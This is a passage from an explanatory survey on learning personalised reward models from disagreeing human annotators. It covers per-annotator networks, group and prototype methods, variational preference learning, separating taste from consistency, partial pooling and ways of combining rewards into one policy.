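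The assumption of one true answer is reasonable for some tasks, such as classifying small brain lesions, which have a real type even when a scan doesn't show it clearly. In *Let's agree to disagree* (2019), Sudre, Gomez Anson and colleagues trained a network on six raters' classifications of these lesions to predict both the consensus and each rater's own labels. Its predictions suggested that two raters had labelled inconsistently, and both said they had undergone clinical retraining, which might have changed how they labelled. Leaving these two raters out improved the prediction of the consensus. But retraining may have made them more accurate than the others, in which case a method that measures reliability by agreement would have wrongly rated them as less reliable.

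Whether a personal standard counts as unreliability depends on what the judgments are for. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) estimate how reviewers for a machine-learning conference collectively turn scores for contribution, soundness and presentation into an overall rating. They treat a reviewer's departures from this collective rule as bias, and estimate that removing it would change nearly 16% of decisions. This makes sense if the conference wants all reviewers to weigh the criteria alike, but it would suppress legitimate differences if reviewers are free to weigh them differently.

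### A separate output for each annotator

Models of taste drop the assumption of one true answer. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained a language network to predict each annotator's labels separately. The network uses the same layers for all annotators to turn a text into a list of numbers, then a separate final layer for each annotator to turn those numbers into a label. Because everyone's labels train the shared layers, predictions for an annotator who labelled only some of the texts still benefit from the other annotators' labels.

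Davani and colleagues argue that majority voting itself adds noise. If most of the people who label one post find a phrase offensive, but most of those who label another post containing it do not, the two majority labels contradict each other even though every annotator was consistent. A network trained on the majority labels has to model the contradiction as random noise.

They tested the method on 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that the network flagged, and is given here out of 100. A network trained on majority labels scored 57.3 at predicting the majority label. Predicting each annotator's label and then taking the majority of the predictions scored 59.5. At predicting individual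 annotators' labels, the shared network scored 63.2 and 18 separately trained networks scored 60.9, so sharing information between annotators helped. The researchers didn't report how well the majority-label network predicts individuals' labels, so these results don't show how much it helps to know who is labelling.

The method needs many labels from each person. On a dataset of emotions with 82 annotators, it beat the majority-label network on only two of six emotions. Twenty-nine annotators had fewer than 1,000 training labels, and some had never marked a particular emotion as present. With only the other 53 annotators, the method did better on four of the six emotions, although the ranges of scores still overlapped.

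A separate output for each annotator can't help with people who weren't in the training data, and it learns little about those who gave few answers. Grouping annotators gives each output more answers to learn from. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and trains one output for each group. It reports better predictions than either majority labels or a separate model for each annotator, with less computation than the separate models.

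### Groups and prototypes

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) sort people into groups whose members share a reward model. Their version of EM alternates between assigning each person to the group whose model makes that person's choices most probable and refitting each group's model to its members' comparisons. The analyst chooses the number of groups.

Assigning people to the right group requires several comparisons from each person. Suppose there are two equally large groups, one whose members choose the detailed response 80% of the time and one whose members choose it 20% of the time. With one comparison per person, the method would put a fifth of them in the wrong group even with exact estimates of both groups' rewards. With five comparisons the error rate falls to about 6%, and with eleven to about 1%.

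Chakraborty and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to simulate 60 annotators, half from each of two groups with different preferences. By the fourth round, the method had assigned every annotator to the correct group. A single reward shared by both groups predicted 70.4% of one group's choices correctly when the groups were equally large, but only 42.0%, which is worse than guessing, when that group was outnumbered ten to one.

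In *PAL* (2024), Chen, Rege and colleagues allow people to fall between groups. The model learns a small number of shared prototypes, each representing a type of taste, and describes each person as a weighted average of them. Only the weights differ from person to person. In the original version, people tend to prefer the response closer to their own ideal point.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a simpler version, in which the reward is the dot product of the response's features and the person's ideal point. Suppose one prototype represents a preference for detail alone and another a preference for warmth alone, and a person has a weight of 0.7 on the first and 0.3 on the second. A response with 2 units of detail and no warmth gets a reward of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and one with 2 units of warmth and no detail gets 0.3 × 2 =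 0.6. The difference is 0.8, so under a Bradley–Terry model this person would choose the detailed response with probability σ(0.8), or about 69%.

To add a new user, the developer keeps the prototypes fixed and estimates only that person's weights, which takes far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Chen and colleagues found that using more prototypes requires more comparisons per person. In simulations with too few comparisons per person, a model with several prototypes did worse than a model with one.

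### From a few comparisons to a personal reward

Variational preference learning needs no fixed number of groups or prototypes. It is the method of Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. The calculation for one person has three steps:

1. An encoder network reads a few of the person's comparisons, D, including which response won each one.
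2. It outputs a normal distribution, q(z | D), over a short list of numbers, z, called a latent vector. The vector stands for whatever affects the person's choices, and nobody specifies in advance what its numbers mean.
3. The reward model takes in a prompt, a response and a value of z drawn from that distribution, and returns the response's reward for this person.

Training adjusts both networks to maximise

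E[log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))] − KL(q(z | D) ‖ p(z)),

where E is the average over z drawn from q(z | D), and x, y⁺ and y⁻ are a prompt and the responses the person preferred and rejected. The left-hand term is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with a personal reward. The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's distribution and a prior, p(z), which is the same for everyone. It acts as a penalty that keeps the latent vector close to the prior unless the person's choices give a good reason to move it.

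Suppose z is a single number, the value a person places on one unit of detail, and the prior is a standard normal distribution. If the person compares three pairs of responses that differ by one unit of detail and chooses the more detailed response each time, the most probable z is 0.88, which implies a 71% chance of choosing the more detailed response in another such comparison. After ten such choices out of ten, the most probable z is 1.63 and the chance is 84%. Without the prior, the estimate of z would be infinite in both cases.

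Poddar and colleagues tested the method on language models using simulated users, and removed the pairs on which all the users agreed. In one dataset, one user always preferred the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. These two users disagreed on every remaining pair, so no single reward could do much better than guessing. A Bradley–Terry reward built on the small language model GPT-2 predicted 49.8% of choices, the distributional model of Siththaranjan and colleagues predicted 49.6%, and variational preference learning predicted 74.7%. With four simulated users, variational preference learning predicted 61.5% and Bradley–Terry 53.5%. The results show that the encoder can recover distinct tastes when they exist, but not how common such tastes are.

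They also reversed some of the answers that the encoder used to identify each user. The method still beat the alternatives when a quarter of those answers were wrong, and longer lists of comparisons helped. When half were wrong, the answers contained no information about the user, and the method did no better than Bradley–Terry.

### Strength of preference or consistency

Reliability models let people differ only in how often they get the shared answer right, and taste models usually let them differ only in what they want. A joint model has both:

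P(i chooses A over B) = σ(λ(i) · [u(i, A) − u(i, B)]),

where u(i, A) is the utility of A for person i, and λ(i) is how consistently that person's choices follow their utilities.

The choices determine only the product of the utility difference and the annotator's consistency. Someone with a utility difference of 1 and a consistency of 2 chooses A 88% of the time, and so does someone with a difference of 4 and a consistency of 0.5. Asking either of them again gives a better estimate of the 88%, but it doesn't show whether they care little about the choice or care more but answer carelessly.

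The relative importance of different qualities is easier to learn. Suppose a person's fitted utility is a weighted sum of detail and warmth.

| Person | Fitted weight on detail | Fitted weight on warmth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cai | 1 | 2 |

Ana's weights are exactly twice Ben's. She may care twice as much about both qualities, or she may have the same preferences as Ben but answer more consistently. Cai's weights are not a multiple of anyone else's, so no difference in consistency can explain them. Cai cares more about warmth, relative to detail, than Ana and Ben do.

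Economists and marketing researchers have argued for decades about how to separate differences in taste from differences in consistency. In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere pointed out that two groups' fitted weights can differ simply because one group's choices contain more random error. They proposed testing whether one set of weights is a constant multiple of the other before concluding that tastes differ. Later researchers used mixed logit models, in which the weights vary from person to person, and some added a random consistency factor to separate the two. Stephane Hess and John Rose argued in 2012 that this attempt was misguided. If some people have large weights on everything and others have small ones, researchers can model the pattern as differences in consistency or as correlated differences in taste. In their view, models with a consistency factor fit better because they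 allow a more flexible distribution of weights, not because they isolate consistency.

An analyst can fix the scale by assumption. Setting λ to 1 for everyone makes careful people appear to care more, as in the college-grant example. Giving everyone's weights the same overall size attributes every difference in scale to consistency, so it assumes that no one cares more than anyone else. In studies of purchases, researchers often divide the other weights by the weight on price. This cancels λ and expresses each preference in money, but comparing people this way assumes that a dollar is worth the same to all of them. The method also requires a price, which comparisons of chatbot responses rarely include.

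The 80/20 case is an extreme form of the same problem. Crowd-BT gives everyone the same utilities, so it can only represent the 20 as unreliable. A taste model with a fixed, positive λ can only represent them as having opposite preferences, even if they had confused the buttons. A few comparisons of a sensible response with gibberish would help distinguish these explanations, because people who like brevity would still choose the sensible response, while people who had confused the buttons would choose the gibberish.

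Neither PAL nor variational preference learning has a separate term for consistency, so an annotator's inconsistency affects the estimate of their taste. An annotator who chooses at random will probably be placed midway between prototypes with opposite preferences, and so look like someone with moderate preferences. Poddar and colleagues noticed that the rewards for different latent vectors could have very different scales, which made it harder to train one system on all of them. They replaced each reward with what is effectively a personal Borda score, calculated against other responses in the dataset. These scores always lie between 0 and 1, but they are still closer together for an inconsistent person than for a consistent one with the same preferences.

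### What the data must contain

A personal reward model needs annotator identifiers that recur. If each person makes only one comparison, the identifiers add no information beyond the pooled share.

| Data from each person | What they can show |
| --- | --- |
| One comparison | The pooled share only |
| One comparison, plus age, country or similar information | Average differences between those groups |
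| Several different comparisons in one session | Tastes for general qualities such as length, mixed with that day's mood |
| Several different comparisons over several sessions | Lasting tastes for general qualities |
| The same comparisons repeated over several sessions | Lasting tastes for particular responses, separated from slips |

Each row assumes that the model describes people's choices reasonably well, and none of these designs separates strength of preference from consistency.

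Background information about annotators is a limited substitute for more comparisons. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimated how generously each of about 1,400 participants in PRISM scored chatbot responses, and how strongly their scores rose with a shared reward model's predictions. He then tested whether six traits, including age, education and political orientation, explained these differences. Only one weak relationship survived correction for multiple tests, with gender explaining 1.8% of the variance in generosity.

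People's comparisons need to overlap. If one annotator compares only answers about programming and another only poems, a difference in how often they choose the longer response could reflect the tasks instead of their tastes. Having everyone judge a shared set of pairs solves this problem directly. A network can also compare people who judged similar responses, but only if it correctly identifies the qualities those responses share.

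PRISM meets some of these requirements. *PEARL* (2026) describes it as the only public dataset that combines persistent user identifiers, people's stated preferences, numerical scores and several candidate responses to the same prompt. That study kept only the 18.5% of interactions that had four candidates and a clear difference between the best and worst scores. The filter removes near-ties, where preferences reverse most easily, so the results provide little evidence of how well personal models handle unstable preferences.

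### Tests on the same person's other choices

The natural way to test a personal model is to check how well it predicts new choices by the same person. Chen and colleagues ran this test with real annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. With one prototype, which gives everyone the same reward, the model correctly predicted 59.3% of new choices by people in the training data. It predicted 59.7% with five prototypes and 59.5% with ten.

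Even this small gain may not come from personal taste. For people outside the training data, Chen and colleagues used the average of everyone else's weights, so the model had no information about them as individuals. Moving from one prototype to five still raised accuracy for them from 59.2% to 59.5%, so most of the improvement also appeared without personal weights.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the dataset contained little disagreement to learn. Its annotators followed strict criteria, and its developers kept only annotators who agreed with them often enough. A dataset of image comparisons also contained little disagreement. More than one user had labelled 12,487 of its training pairs, and they disagreed on only 701. When the researchers added artificial differences in taste by applying coloured filters to the images, the personal model reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for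 a single reward model. The method can detect large, stable differences, but these real datasets show few of them.

Retests limit how much accuracy any personal model can achieve. Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a comparison with probability q. The best possible prediction is right with probability q, while the person agrees with themselves on a retest with probability q² + (1 − q)². If the average self-agreement rate is R, the best possible accuracy lies between

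R and [1 + √(2R − 1)] / 2.

The 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies a ceiling on accuracy between 68% and 80%, ignoring sampling error. The ceiling is 80% if all answers are equally stable, and 68% if some never change and the rest are coin tosses. A model that scored above the ceiling would be suspect, because it might have learned from comparisons made in the same session as the test comparisons and predicted the annotator's passing mood as well as their lasting taste. Training on one session and testing on a later one would avoid this.

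The summary results are well below that range, so instability alone probably doesn't explain why PAL did so poorly, though the 68% comes from different people and a different task. None of these tests measured both retest consistency and predictive accuracy for the same people, so researchers can't tell how much of a personal model's remaining error comes from individual inconsistency and how much from tastes it hasn't learned.

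A much better estimate of someone's taste may only slightly improve predictions of their next answer if that answer contains a lot of noise, so a small gain in accuracy doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing about taste. When Kitch and Shah modelled real hotel ratings, their method reduced the avoidable part of the prediction error by as much as 69% compared with a standard linear model. Predictions of individual ratings improved much less, because this reduction was small relative to the noise in the ratings. Their model describes reviewers collectively, but the same reasoning applies to models of individual people.

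*PRISM-X* (2026) asks people to judge the result directly. Participants talk to four models at once for two minutes, then rank them by preference and by how personalised they felt, in each of four domains. Asking both is useful because a model can feel personalised without being preferred. But each person ranks the models only once per domain, so a change in their ranking between domains could reflect either the domain or their own inconsistency.

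### Unstable answers and partial pooling

These tests raise an objection to personalisation. If people's answers are unstable, a model may mistake a few chance choices for a lasting preference and continue to act on it. The usual reply is partial pooling, which moves each person's estimate towards the population average, and moves it further when the person's own data are weak. The weight on the person's own estimate is

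ω = τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the true variance between people and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. The rest of the weight goes to the population average.

If the estimate is a person's log-odds of choosing a detailed response over a brief one, and that person chooses each about equally often, V is roughly 4 divided by the number of comparisons.

| Comparisons by the person | Weight if τ² = 1 | Weight if τ² = 0.25 |
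| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 16 | 80% | 50% |
| 64 | 94% | 80% |

Suppose the average person is evenly divided. When τ² is 1, about two-thirds of people choose the detailed response between 27% and 73% of the time. When τ² is 0.25, the range narrows to 38% to 62%, and a person needs four times as many comparisons to receive the same weight.

The method also estimates τ² from the data by subtracting the variance expected from sampling error from the observed variance between people's separate estimates. If people differ no more than chance would predict, the result is close to zero and everyone gets nearly the same reward. Partial pooling therefore answers the objection when the instability consists of independent mistakes.

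Raj applied this method to PRISM scores. A single reward model predicted how good each response was, and a formula with each annotator's own generosity and slope converted that prediction into the score they would give. On held-out scores from the same people, the typical error was 25.5 points out of 100 with one formula for everyone, 23.7 with a separate formula for each person, and 23.3 with partial pooling. The method also reduced errors on the harm ratings in PluriHarms by 9.7%.

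These gains come from modeling how people use the scale, not which responses they prefer. Most of the improvement remained when Raj scrambled the reward model's predictions, so it came from learning how generous each person was, and that generosity cancels out when two of the same person's scores are compared. The personal slopes don't normally change which response a person is predicted to prefer, because a positive slope keeps the predictions in the same order. The shared formula and the partially pooled one therefore predicted the same 68.3% of preferences. PEBS shows that partial pooling works on real annotators' scores, but it doesn't model differences in which response people prefer.

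Partial pooling is a limited defence against instability because it treats a person's answers as independent evidence, when a mood can push a whole session's answers in the same direction. Twenty comparisons made on one irritable afternoon may look like strong evidence of a taste for brevity. Poddar and colleagues' test doesn't cover this case, because they reversed answers at random, and random errors tend to cancel out. Collecting each person's comparisons over several days is a better safeguard.

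Partial pooling also treats people with few answers as more typical than they may be. If someone has firm but unusual preferences and has made only four comparisons, their estimated reward will be close to the majority's. Pooling reduces the average error across the population, but it makes estimates less accurate mainly for people with rare tastes, especially if they also contribute less data. Pooling towards a group average instead of the overall average would help if the developer can identify the right group.

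### One policy for many personal rewards

A system that gives each user a different response can use personal rewards directly if the user has supplied some comparisons. Many developers instead train one policy for everyone and must still decide how to combine the rewards. An and Du list how to aggregate diverse preferences and how to govern training objectives among the open problems in their field.

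Chakraborty and colleagues use a max-min rule, which trains the policy to maximise the average reward of whichever group currently does worst. In one of their simulated tests, GPT-4 judged whether the trained model's answers suited each group better than the starting model's. The max-min policy won 57.5% of comparisons for the first group and 60.0% for the second. A policy trained on a single reward, with the second group outnumbered ten to one, won 55.1% for the first group and 45.1% for the second. With only 50 test prompts, each of these figures has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the size of the second group's gain is very uncertain. The max-min rule also protects a group equally whether it contains half the population or one person in a hundred.

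Averaging the personal rewards gives larger groups more influence, but the result also depends on the scale of each person's rewards, which their choices can't determine. Suppose 60% of people have a fitted reward difference of 1 in favour of A, and the other 40% have a difference of 2 in favour of B. The average is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so B wins. But if the 40% feel no more strongly than the others and just answer twice as consistently, their true difference is also 1, and the average becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, so A wins. The comparisons fit both explanations, so the response everyone gets depends on what the developer assumes about consistency.
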